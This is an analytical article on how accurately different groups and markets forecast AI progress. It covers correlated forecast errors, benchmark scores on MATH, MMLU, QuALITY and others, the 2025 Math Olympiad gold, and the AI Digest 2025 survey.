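The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were much closer to his than those of the group that had time to copy him. The crowd's forecasts were already very similar to his on the day he published, so it can hardly have copied his post, although he may have looked at its numbers first. An earlier date shows that influence was possible, but we would need a citation, a sudden change after publication, or a written explanation to tell whether it happened.

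In the XPT's discussions, one participant cited Steinhardt's experiment as a warning against underestimating progress, because its 2021 forecast for MATH was 12.7% and the actual result was 50.3%. This link between the two sources probably reduced their shared error, since a forecaster in one learned from a mistake in the other.

At least one person took part in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT. He did not forecast on the MMLU question, among others, because he had learned how well GPT-4 scored on it months before the public did. He also guessed that Hypermind's practice of plotting current scores pulled less informed traders toward low forecasts. LEAP's baselines raise the same concern.

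### The effective number of sources

The effect of overlap depends on how strongly the sources' errors go together. Suppose there are $k$ sources whose errors are typically the same size, $\sigma$, and that the average correlation between the errors of any two is $r$. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one source's error tells you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means they always make the same error. The expected squared error of the sources' simple average is

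$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k^2}\left[k + k(k-1)r\right] = \sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

The $k$ in the brackets comes from each source's own error, and the rest from the pairs. With independent sources, the average of $k_{\text{eff}}$ of them would have a squared error of $\sigma^2 / k_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

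| Average correlation of errors | Three sources are worth | Error of their average, compared with one source | Ten sources are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 58% | 10 |
| 0.6 | About 1.4 | 86% | About 1.6 |
| 0.9 | About 1.1 | 97% | About 1.1 |

Adding more sources of the same kind soon stops helping. When $r$ is positive, the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, so with a correlation of 0.6, even a hundred sources are equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones. If some sources tend to be too early when others are too late, $r$ can be negative, and three sources are then equivalent to more than three independent ones. This is why it can help to combine groups with opposite biases, even when neither is very accurate.

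Large panels can be close to duplicates even when their members have little in common. If any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, whether or not they belong to the same panel, the correlation between the averages of two panels of $n$ people is

$$r = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}$$

If any two people's errors correlate at only $\rho = 0.1$, the errors in the averages of two 60-person panels correlate at $r = 0.87$. With 300 people in each panel, $r$ rises to 0.97, because averaging removes individual mistakes and leaves shared ones. If the correlation between people on different panels is 0.05, half that within a panel, $r$ falls to about 0.43 for panels of 60. The calculation is exact for means, and medians should behave much the same.

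Individual experts on the LEAP panel disagree widely, but the Forecasting Research Institute found few significant differences between the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. When it compared the four groups in pairs, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would by chance alone. The groups could be confirming each other, but they could equally share an error, and the size of the panel can't rule that out.

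### Estimating the correlation

Estimating the correlation between sources' errors requires resolved questions that several sources answered at about the same time. Agreement on open questions doesn't show that their errors are correlated, because two very accurate forecasters would also agree. The table shows two invented sources' forecasts of three benchmark scores, with each error calculated as the forecast minus the result.

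| Question | Error of source A | Error of source B | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 points | −12 points | −16 points |
| 2 | −10 points | −20 points | −15 points |
| 3 | −15 points | −16 points | −15.5 points |

Both sources were too low every time, so averaging them hardly helps. A spreadsheet's correlation function gives −1 for these errors, as if they cancelled out perfectly, because it subtracts each source's average error and so ignores that both were about 15 points too low throughout. The shared bias is included if you multiply the two errors on each question, average the products, and divide by the average squared error. This gives $r = 0.89$, which makes the two sources worth about 1.06 independent sources.

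Three questions are far too few to estimate $r$ well, and questions on closely related benchmarks add less information than unrelated ones would. Shared surprises suggest that $r$ is well above zero for near-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers LEAP's fourth wave, reports that benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. Nobody can measure $r$ for AGI dates yet, but trying 0.6 and 0.9 will show whether a conclusion depends on treating the sources as independent.

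### Agreement as evidence and agreement as an echo

Sarma and colleagues call expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power independent approaches, and say that their common shift toward earlier AGI dates strengthens the signal. The methods differ, but the people using them all saw the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which probably account for much of the shift. The shift is therefore better read as several groups interpreting the same evidence in the same way. Their agreement is still some evidence, since any of the groups could have decided that chatbots had little to do with AGI, but it is weaker evidence than three separate discoveries would be.

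The identical medians on the Millennium Prize Problems are weaker evidence than they look. Experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and a yes required the Clay Mathematics Institute, the prize's sponsor, to recognise a solution. Its rules require at least two years between publication and recognition, so forecasters who noticed this would give a lower probability of a yes by 2030. Two groups could therefore disagree widely about how good AI will be at mathematics and still give similar answers.

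A market that copies a platform's question is even less independent. Traders on Manifold's version of Metaculus's strong AGI question can look up the Metaculus median in a minute, and probably should. The market also has only 23 traders, so its agreement with Metaculus adds very little evidence.

Agreement is most convincing when it comes from people chosen because they disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the skeptics and the concerned group gave almost the same high chance that AI would outperform humans at most cognitive work by 2100. Both groups had read the same background material, so their forecasts aren't fully independent. But the selection favoured disagreement, and the groups still disagreed about the chance of catastrophe.

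Forecasts that people made before seeing anyone else's are also more useful for checking agreement. If two XPT groups already agreed in the initial stage, when everyone worked alone, persuasion within the tournament can't be the reason. A change between stages is harder to interpret because forecasters may be responding to news as well as to each other's arguments. For example, the superforecasters raised their forecasts for the MATH benchmark a lot during the tournament, but a new model had lifted the best score from 7% to 50% at about the time they were submitting their initial forecasts.

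When forecasters have seen each other's numbers, disagreement can be more informative than agreement. The XPT team that cited Metaculus's median gave a later date, so it was clearly relying on its own judgment, good or bad. If it had given the same date, it might have been copying.

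## Compare the sources on questions that have resolved

Very few questions about AI have both a known answer and forecasts from more than one kind of source. The best documented are about scores on three benchmarks (sets of test questions used to compare AI systems) and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Most forecasters underestimated progress, some by much more than others.

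A comparison between two groups is fair if they answered the same question at about the same time and with access to the same news. Otherwise, one group may do better only because it had an easier question or forecast later. Some obvious comparisons are far from fair, especially those about the Olympiad.

### What the benchmarks measure

MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, with no answer options to choose from. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to postgraduate level, in subjects such as law, medicine and history. QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The score on each is the percentage of questions a system gets right, and forecasters predicted the best score that any system would reach by a certain date.

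### MATH and MMLU in June 2023

In Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind, forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. In the first year, the results on both MATH and MMLU were far above nearly everything the forecasters had thought likely. Steinhardt and the experts he talked to had also expected lower scores. He registered his own forecasts for the second year.

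Hypermind's forecasters, the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt all predicted the highest accuracy that would be credibly claimed for any machine-learning system following certain rules, such as not training on the test questions. OpenAI researchers set the MATH record by training GPT-4 further on worked solutions, while GPT-4 set the MMLU record without that extra training.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
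| Best score on 30 June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |
| Steinhardt, 17 July 2022 | Result at his 41st percentile | Result at his 66th percentile |
| Metaculus crowd, 17 July 2022 | Close to Steinhardt's forecast, a little higher | Close to Steinhardt's forecast, a little higher |
| Hypermind, closed 14 August 2022 | Result inside a fairly narrow range | Result far above the range; the median was 72.5% in mid-July |

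The 41st percentile means Steinhardt had given a 41% chance to a score of 69.6% or lower, so his median was slightly too high. On MMLU his median was too low, and by more. Neither miss counts against him, because a well-calibrated forecaster's results should be spread evenly across the percentiles over time.

From reading the two curves, without calculating a score, he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. The crowd expected a little more progress on both benchmarks, which made it less accurate than him on MATH but more accurate, by a larger margin, on MMLU. With only two questions, which he noted is a tiny sample, the crowd's lead could easily be luck.

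He put Hypermind last because of its miss on MMLU, though he thought it did better than either of the others on MATH, where its range was narrower and still contained the answer. The MMLU miss was the third time in four forecasts, counting both benchmarks in both years, that the result fell outside Hypermind's 90% range. If those ranges had contained the truth 90% of the time and the misses were independent, the chance of three or more misses in four would have been about 1 in 270. The misses were probably related, since the same new models tend to raise both scores, so the true chance was higher, but still low.

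The wording was the same for all three, and Steinhardt and Metaculus forecast on the same day. Hypermind's forecasters had four more weeks, which should have helped them, so their miss on MMLU looks worse. The platform may have made their forecasts less accurate. One participant remembered that the previous year's version had limited how wide a range people could enter, and asked whether the 2023 figures still included forecasts from a year earlier that nobody had updated. If they did, part of Hypermind's forecast predated the surprises of 2022.

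Steinhardt had published his reasoning, so he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. This isn't possible with a crowd median, which comes without reasons. On MATH, he had listed several possible improvements and found a gain of 14 points easy to imagine. The actual gain was nearly 20. He attributed about 8 points to a training method related to one on his list, and about 11 to GPT-4 being larger, better proportioned and trained on more data. He had forgotten that newer models would also learn from more data, and that a new record-holder could be worse than the old one in some respects. GPT-4, for example, had seen less specialised mathematics. He called his reasoning on MATH good but not great. On MMLU, he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from bigger general-purpose models.

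Later accounts have mixed up the results for 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues write that the experiment found AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimating progress, with the truth in the far right tail of their distributions. But Steinhardt used that phrase for Hypermind's 2022 forecasts, and his evidence about experts that year came from informal conversations. For 2023, he concluded that Metaculus had been well calibrated and that the experts in the XPT had done fairly well.

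### MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in the XPT

XPT participants forecast scores for 2024 and 2030, so nobody can grade their forecasts against June 2023 results. Steinhardt wrote his comparison in the summer of 2023 and judged them provisionally, using Metaculus's forecast for 2024 as a stand-in for the truth. The Metaculus medians at the time were 88.9% for MATH and 90.2% for MMLU, both higher than either XPT group's. He asked how likely the Metaculus crowd thought it was that the 2024 score would exceed each group's 95th percentile.

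| Chance of exceeding the group's 95th percentile, according to Metaculus in August 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |

On this evidence, the experts did better, although both groups seemed overconfident. A weakness of the method is that the crowd had an extra year of news, including GPT-4, and could itself have been wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since graded the forecasts against the real results. It reports the probability each group gave to what happened:

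| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

These figures are presumably the chance each group gave to a score at least as high as the real one, since a smooth forecast gives almost no probability to any exact score. On that reading, a group whose median matched the result would show 50%. The experts were close to that on QuALITY, where the result was at about their 57th percentile. The results were at about the superforecasters' 91st percentile for MATH, 93rd for MMLU and 80th for QuALITY. Both groups forecast too low every time, but no result fell beyond either group's 95th percentile. Metaculus forecasters had put even odds on the MMLU result exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so the superforecasters' miss was a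 little milder than Steinhardt had feared.

This is the fairest comparison between two kinds of source for AI benchmarks, because both groups answered the same questions in the same tournament and could read each other's arguments before it closed.

The superforecasters and the experts didn't begin with the same information. In their initial forecasts for MATH, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the top score would exceed 55% in about two years, when Google's Minerva model had just reached 50%. Steinhardt thought they had missed Minerva, perhaps because they were short of time, but he also took the forecast as a sign of poor intuitions about the pace of progress. The experts may have done better only because they heard about the model sooner. By the final stage everyone had had months to catch up, so missing the news can't easily explain the remaining gap.

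The wording left open whether models could use code, which could change which forecasters look right. In August 2023, researchers reported a MATH score of 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Someone who had helped collect human results for the benchmark objected that such scores shouldn't count, since students take most of these competitions without calculators, and said that a comment on a Metaculus question had specified this in early 2022. The same person conceded that Steinhardt's own Metaculus question might not contain the restriction. The score without code was 69.6%, and the gap between the two is about three quarters of what the field had gained in the previous year. The XPT experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%, so AI had passed it sixteen months early if code was allowed and was still about ten points short if it wasn't.

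Steinhardt also registered a forecast for MATH in 2024 at around the same time as the XPT. His median was close to the experts', at 80.7% against 80%, but his 95th percentile was higher, at 97.5% against 95%. Metaculus forecasters later gave a 7% chance of a result above his 95th percentile and a 15% chance of one above theirs. He attributed his higher 95th percentile to practice, because most new forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be.

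His overall ranking put Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and Hypermind. The order of the two XPT groups has held up against the actual results. The rest of the ranking compares forecasts for June 2023 with forecasts for 2024, so it is much less certain how the XPT groups rank against Metaculus and Hypermind.

The experts' performance surprised him, because a year earlier he had thought that experts were underestimating progress even more than the Hypermind forecasters were. He suggested two reasons for the change. Experts who volunteer a forecast may be better than average, and the XPT experts had written down formal numbers with a small amount of money at stake, whereas his earlier impression came from hallway conversations. If effort matters this much, the XPT experts' results are weaker evidence about ESPAI, whose respondents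 answer quickly and aren't scored.

### The 2025 Olympiad

The IMO is the leading mathematics competition for school students. Competitors write full proofs for six problems, three on each of two consecutive days, with four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42. In the summer of 2024, a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard. Just before the 2025 contest on 15 and 16 July, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI system had yet reached the gold-medal standard.

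OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental language model had achieved a gold-medal score of 35 points on the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a statement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also announced a gold-level result.

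Both systems solved the same five problems, which was just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal depended a good deal on which problems were set. The five they solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. If one more problem had been as hard as the sixth, both companies would probably have missed gold, and every forecast below would have earned a different score. So a forecast of 45% shortly beforehand was hardly a mistake, even though the question clearly resolved yes.

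### What forecasters said in 2022

The XPT's participants forecast the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the IMO. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts gave the actual outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. As with the benchmarks, both groups had the same wording and deadline, so the comparison is fair. Averaged over the Olympiad question and the three benchmark questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. These four questions are not typical of the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

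Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both AI safety researchers, had forecast almost the same event some months earlier. They disagreed in public about how smoothly AI would progress and looked for a question to bet on. Manifold's market on their bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, quotes what they said. By February 2022, Christiano had settled on an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests up to 2025, and Yudkowsky on at least 16%.

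The table shows the Brier score and Metaculus's baseline score for all four forecasts. A 50% forecast earns zero on the baseline score.

| Forecaster | When | Probability | Brier score | Metaculus baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | −444 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0.85 | −264 |
| XPT experts | October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 | −254 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | At least 16% | 0.71 at most | −164 at least |

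The superforecasters and the experts have nearly the same Brier score, because both gave most of their probability to the wrong answer. Their logarithmic scores differ widely, because the gap depends on the ratio between the probabilities they gave the correct answer, and the experts' probability was almost four times as high.

Yudkowsky's forecast was the closest, and he had the least information. Minerva came out after the bet but before the XPT ended, and the XPT's experts, who knew about it, still ended up at about the same figure as Christiano, who forecast without it. Comparing a group median with two individuals isn't quite fair, though. Christiano and Yudkowsky became known for this bet because they disagreed, and plenty of other people must have made forecasts in 2022 that nobody now quotes.

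The wording also differed, mainly in the detailed conditions. Christiano later explained on the Manifold market how he would judge the bet. A system had to exist before the contest, keep to each day's time limit, and earn its medal without partial credit. A company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best. He said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if an AI had been allowed until the end of 2025 to attempt that year's problems, and a much higher figure if it could have attempted any past contest at any time.

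Christiano's first reaction, before he looked at any problems, was that gold was well over five years away. He raised his forecast within the same week after studying old problems and the scores that earned medals, although nothing had changed in AI. He attributed the low first guess to people overestimating the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and to Yudkowsky having picked the topic they disagreed on most. By his own account, progress in mathematics over the next few years was close to the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

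### What Metaculus was asking

The natural comparison is with Metaculus in late October 2022, when the XPT closed. Metaculus has had a question on this since March 2021, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). But it now covers only open-source systems, which developers publish for anyone to use, so OpenAI's experimental model doesn't qualify.

The Metaculus question already had its open-source condition by July 2024 at the latest. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a LessWrong post written between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2024, describes a bet on the same terms as the question, except that the bettors dropped the open-source condition. The condition probably comes from the IMO Grand Challenge, which set researchers the goal of building an AI that wins gold. When Yudkowsky stated his odds, he complained that the challenge required the AI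 to be open-source before the first day of the contest. The Metaculus question may therefore have had the condition from the start.

Anyone who wants the October 2022 figure has to take it from the question's own forecast history and check the wording in force that month. Copies of the page show the median at later dates:

| Date of the copy | Median date for an open-source gold | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
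| October 2024 | July 2026 | 281 |
| February 2025 | 7 April 2026 | 284 |
| 4 July 2025 | 21 June 2026 | Not shown |
| November 2025 | 28 August 2026 | 297 |

The Metaculus median moved later after two AI systems had reached gold level, because neither was open-source and another summer had passed. A reader who took these dates as forecasts of any AI winning gold would wrongly conclude that Metaculus had been a year too late and that its users had failed to notice the result.

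The February 2025 copy also shows how slowly forecasts update on a little-used question. Its lower quartile was 4 February 2025, so the combined forecast gave about a 25% chance that an open-source system had already won by then, although none had. Interpolating in a straight line to the median gives a 34% chance of a win by the 2025 contest, which falls to about 13% once we account for there having been no win by 4 February. The 13% is rough because the contest takes place once a year, so a sensible forecast would rise in steps each summer.

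Metaculus also had a version of the question closer to what happened, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* It had 15 forecasters and a median of 21 November 2025, with the middle half of the probability between June 2025 and August 2026. By 4 July 2025, the median had moved to January 2026. OpenAI's result didn't count for this question either, at least not immediately, because the company said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

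A sister question on the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, had no such condition in its title. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (2022) gives its resolution date as 3 February 2025. The crowd's last median was 28 November 2025 and its lower quartile was 1 March 2025, so it gave less than a 25% chance to a date that early. The crowd's baseline score was 4.2, barely above zero. None of the other sources seems to have forecast the same event. On this question Metaculus's forecasters also underestimated progress, which they had not done on MATH.

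### Prices shortly before the contest

By the summer of 2025, several platforms had a market on an Olympiad gold, and each defined it differently.

- Manifold's market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet stood at 45% in a copy stored on 12 July 2025, three days before the first paper. It resolved to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The copy comes from an address other than Manifold's main site, and the price may be older than the copy, so it needs a check against the market's own history.
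- Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered the 2025 contest alone and allowed a month for results to appear. Its price was 43% when 329 people had traded. It had been at 77% when only 52 people had traded, and between 38% and 44% once there were about 300. The copies carry no dates for these prices, but the number of traders can only grow, so the price must have fallen a long way from its early level.
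- On Kalshi, a yes cost about 30 cents in spring 2025. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had taken $88,019 in trades and required confirmation from the IMO Grand Challenge's committee and from XTX Markets, a trading firm that funds a prize for AI at Olympiad level.
- Polymarket's contract relied on the same two projects. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, an outside copy of Polymarket's trading data, gives the rules and the volume, about $1 million, but no price from before the contest.

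The last trades that Struct lists show why the rules matter. A yes share on Polymarket sold for a tenth of a cent, apparently near the contract's end in December 2025 and well after OpenAI and Google had announced gold-level scores. Traders were almost sure that neither project would confirm a winner in time. Someone who bought yes in the spring because she correctly predicted those scores would have lost her stake.

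So Kalshi's 30% depended both on AI being good enough and on two specific bodies recognising the achievement, at least one of which had asked for an open-source system. Metaculus's forecasters thought a gold by an open-source system was much less likely than an unrestricted one. On 4 July 2025, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) gave a 17% chance that anyone would win XTX's main prize that year.

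Even Manifold's market on the bet left room for doubt after the event. A commenter on Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that the price had jumped to 93% on OpenAI's announcement, but didn't think the result met the bet's terms yet. It seems to have met most of them. Five complete solutions are worth exactly 35 points, so OpenAI needed no partial credit, and it announced its result within a week of the contest, a period in which Christiano had promised to give developers the benefit of the doubt.

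Manifold's traders look far better than the XPT's participants, at 45% against 8.6% and 2.3%. But the traders were forecasting two and a half years later, after GPT-4, the 2024 silver medal and the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. The gap mostly reflects how much had changed since 2022. A fair comparison with the XPT would need Manifold's price from October 2022, and a fair comparison with Metaculus would need a Metaculus question without the open-source condition.

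### Who was closer, and how fair each comparison is

| Comparison | Who was closer | Same wording? | Same date? | Same information? | How fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and MMLU, June 2023: Metaculus and Steinhardt | Metaculus, slightly | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Fair, but only two questions |
| The same scores: Metaculus and Hypermind | Metaculus on MMLU, Hypermind on MATH | Yes | Hypermind closed four weeks later | Hypermind had more | Fair; the extra time favoured Hypermind |
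| MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, 2024: XPT experts and superforecasters | Experts on all three | Yes | Yes | Nearly, by the final stage | Fair |
| MATH and MMLU: XPT groups and Metaculus | Probably Metaculus | Yes in substance, but for different years | No, where Metaculus's figures are from August 2023 | No | Weak |
| Olympiad gold: XPT experts and superforecasters | Experts | Yes | Yes | Nearly, by the final stage | Fair, but one event that depended partly on luck |
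| Olympiad gold: XPT groups, Christiano and Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky | Similar | The two men forecast about eight months earlier | The XPT had more | Reasonable, but it sets two individuals against group medians |
| Olympiad gold: XPT groups and Metaculus | Unknown | No, if the open-source condition already applied in 2022 | Only with Metaculus's October 2022 figure | Yes, at that date | Not possible from the later medians |
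| Olympiad gold: XPT groups and Manifold | Manifold | Similar | No, more than two years apart | No | Unfair to the XPT |
| Olympiad gold, 2025: Manifold and Kalshi | Manifold | No, since Kalshi needed outside confirmation | Roughly, to within a few months | Nearly | Weak |

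## Score the one-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Most of the forecasts scored so far date from 2022, before ChatGPT, and the XPT's participants forecast about two years ahead or more. Since late 2024, several groups have forecast AI progress about a year ahead, with much better information. Their results help show whether forecasters still underestimate AI over a shorter period. A survey about 2025 is the most complete test because all of its questions have closed. Most questions about 2026 stay open until 31 December.

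### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. The organisers promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and in their own networks, so most respondents probably already followed AI closely.

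Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the two organisers, found that 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, while ESPAI's median researcher gave 5%. Some respondents had strong forecasting records, including Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, who finished 14th.

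Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. These dates aren't directly comparable with ESPAI's 2042, because Binksmith and colleagues report that the question covered only *cognitive* tasks, while ESPAI's definition includes physical work. Epoch AI's article gives the question's definition without the word "cognitive".

The table shows the seven questions that asked for a number. The last column gives the share of the actual change that the median forecast predicted. For example, if a score rose from 20% to 100%, a forecast of 60% predicted half of the change.

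| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result for 2025 | Share of change predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: seven open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 matches an engineer's reference solution | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified: 500 real problems in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench: 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
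| OSWorld: everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath: several hundred very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | About nine times the change |

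The RE-Bench and FrontierMath forecasts look almost perfect, but both have complications. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. The OSWorld score is also uncertain because the benchmark's maintainers replaced or changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the 24.5% and the 72.6% come from rather different tests.

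Of the benchmark forecasts, the one for Cybench was the furthest off. Some respondents relied on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend in scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. The organisers had also given everyone a starting figure of 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. Starting from 45%, the median respondent's expected gain of 27 points would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

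The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, perhaps again partly because of a bad starting figure. Some respondents reasoned from the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3. Binksmith and colleagues didn't count that score, because o3 had five attempts at each problem and got credit for the best one. The best score under the survey's rules was 62% at the end of December. AI 2027 made a similar mistake. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, it forecast 85% by mid-2025 from a starting point of 72%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Epoch AI also noted that all the models it had ever run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median respondent was expecting one system to beat that combined total.

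Respondents could add an 80% range to each answer, and on the benchmarks these ranges were about the right width. Epoch AI's counts add up to 557 of 684 benchmark ranges containing the result, or 81%. The share was 70% for Cybench alone and only 58% for revenue, so many people were both wrong about revenue and too sure of their answer. Fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave a usable range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The 684 ranges also cover only five outcomes, so one more surprise like Cybench would have noticeably lowered the overall share.

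### A model release halfway through the survey

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 while the survey was open, and reported that it had scored about 24% on FrontierMath. The previous record was 2%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the forecasters on the survey's leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it.

The median forecast from those who answered earlier was about 30 points too low, and o3 passed it before 2025 began. The median among later respondents was about 10 points too high, so one piece of news cut the error by about two thirds and reversed its direction. The overall median of 40% was nearly exact because it combined a group that was far too low with a larger group that was somewhat too high. The same survey would have looked much less accurate with a different closing date.

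The two groups were different people, which may account for some of the change, but o3 very likely caused most of it. The later group also started from a figure that was a little too high for this question. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, whereas the question resolved on Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's best score was 18.7%.

### Why revenue was harder to forecast

Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The median respondent expected the three companies' combined annualised revenue to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached almost twice that.

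One possible explanation is that people misread the question and forecast total revenue for the year, which would be lower than annualised revenue in a fast-growing company. Epoch AI read the 33 written explanations and found little sign of this. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to full-year revenue, while the other 22 were vague. The organisers had also supplied annualised figures, so anyone who multiplied those by a growth rate got an annualised answer without thinking about the difference.

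The starting figure explains more of the error. The organisers' $4.7 billion included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. In hindsight, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion by the end of that year and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. The median forecast was 3.4 times the organisers' figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which removes roughly half of the error, measured as a ratio.

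The other half comes from growth that hardly anyone expected. Many respondents extended a trend of two to three times a year, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the better starting point. The actual increase was about 4.8 times.

Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did better on benchmarks than on revenue because they had more good data to extrapolate from. For revenue, the organisers could list only a few scattered press reports, which fits this explanation. Benchmark scores, unlike revenue, also can't exceed 100%, which probably helped by limiting how far forecasts could fall short. Having five benchmarks and only one revenue question probably helped too, because readers see the good benchmark forecasts beside the bad ones. Forecasters predicted 57% of the change in Cybench scores, not much more than the 44% for revenue.

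By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem to more than quadruple, but it rose by less than half. Some expected job losses and safety worries to catch the public's attention within the year. Most answers were round numbers such as 1% or 2%, which suggests that respondents did not think about them for long.

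### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they were not more accurate. On the survey's scoring scale, which ran from around −6 to 2 and on which higher scores were better, the earlier group averaged −0.014 on the benchmarks and the later group averaged 0.059. If the groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

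Forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but people with later dates for HLMI forecast them just as well. This weakens the inference that AI may be on track for HLMI in 2030, the forecasters' median date, which the AI Futures Project itself calls naive. As with LEAP's experts, a late date may reflect doubts about what benchmarks show. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades, and says his main disagreement with Eli Lifland of AI 2027 is over how to interpret benchmarks.

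The AI Futures Project's own staff did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, although Kokotajlo was 8th among those who answered before o3. Their largest leads over the other respondents were on Cybench and public concern. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress. Lifland, who resolved the questions and chose the scoring method, kept his own forecasts anonymous.

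### Risk levels and the virology test

The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI used four levels (low, medium, high and critical) and rated each model before adding safeguards.

| Risk | Change in question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
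| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. Most of that comes from the weapons question, whose resolution is debatable. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote the following month that they would have to leave the question unresolved. Epoch AI's later table lists it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard. Without the weapons question, the Brier score falls to 0.14.

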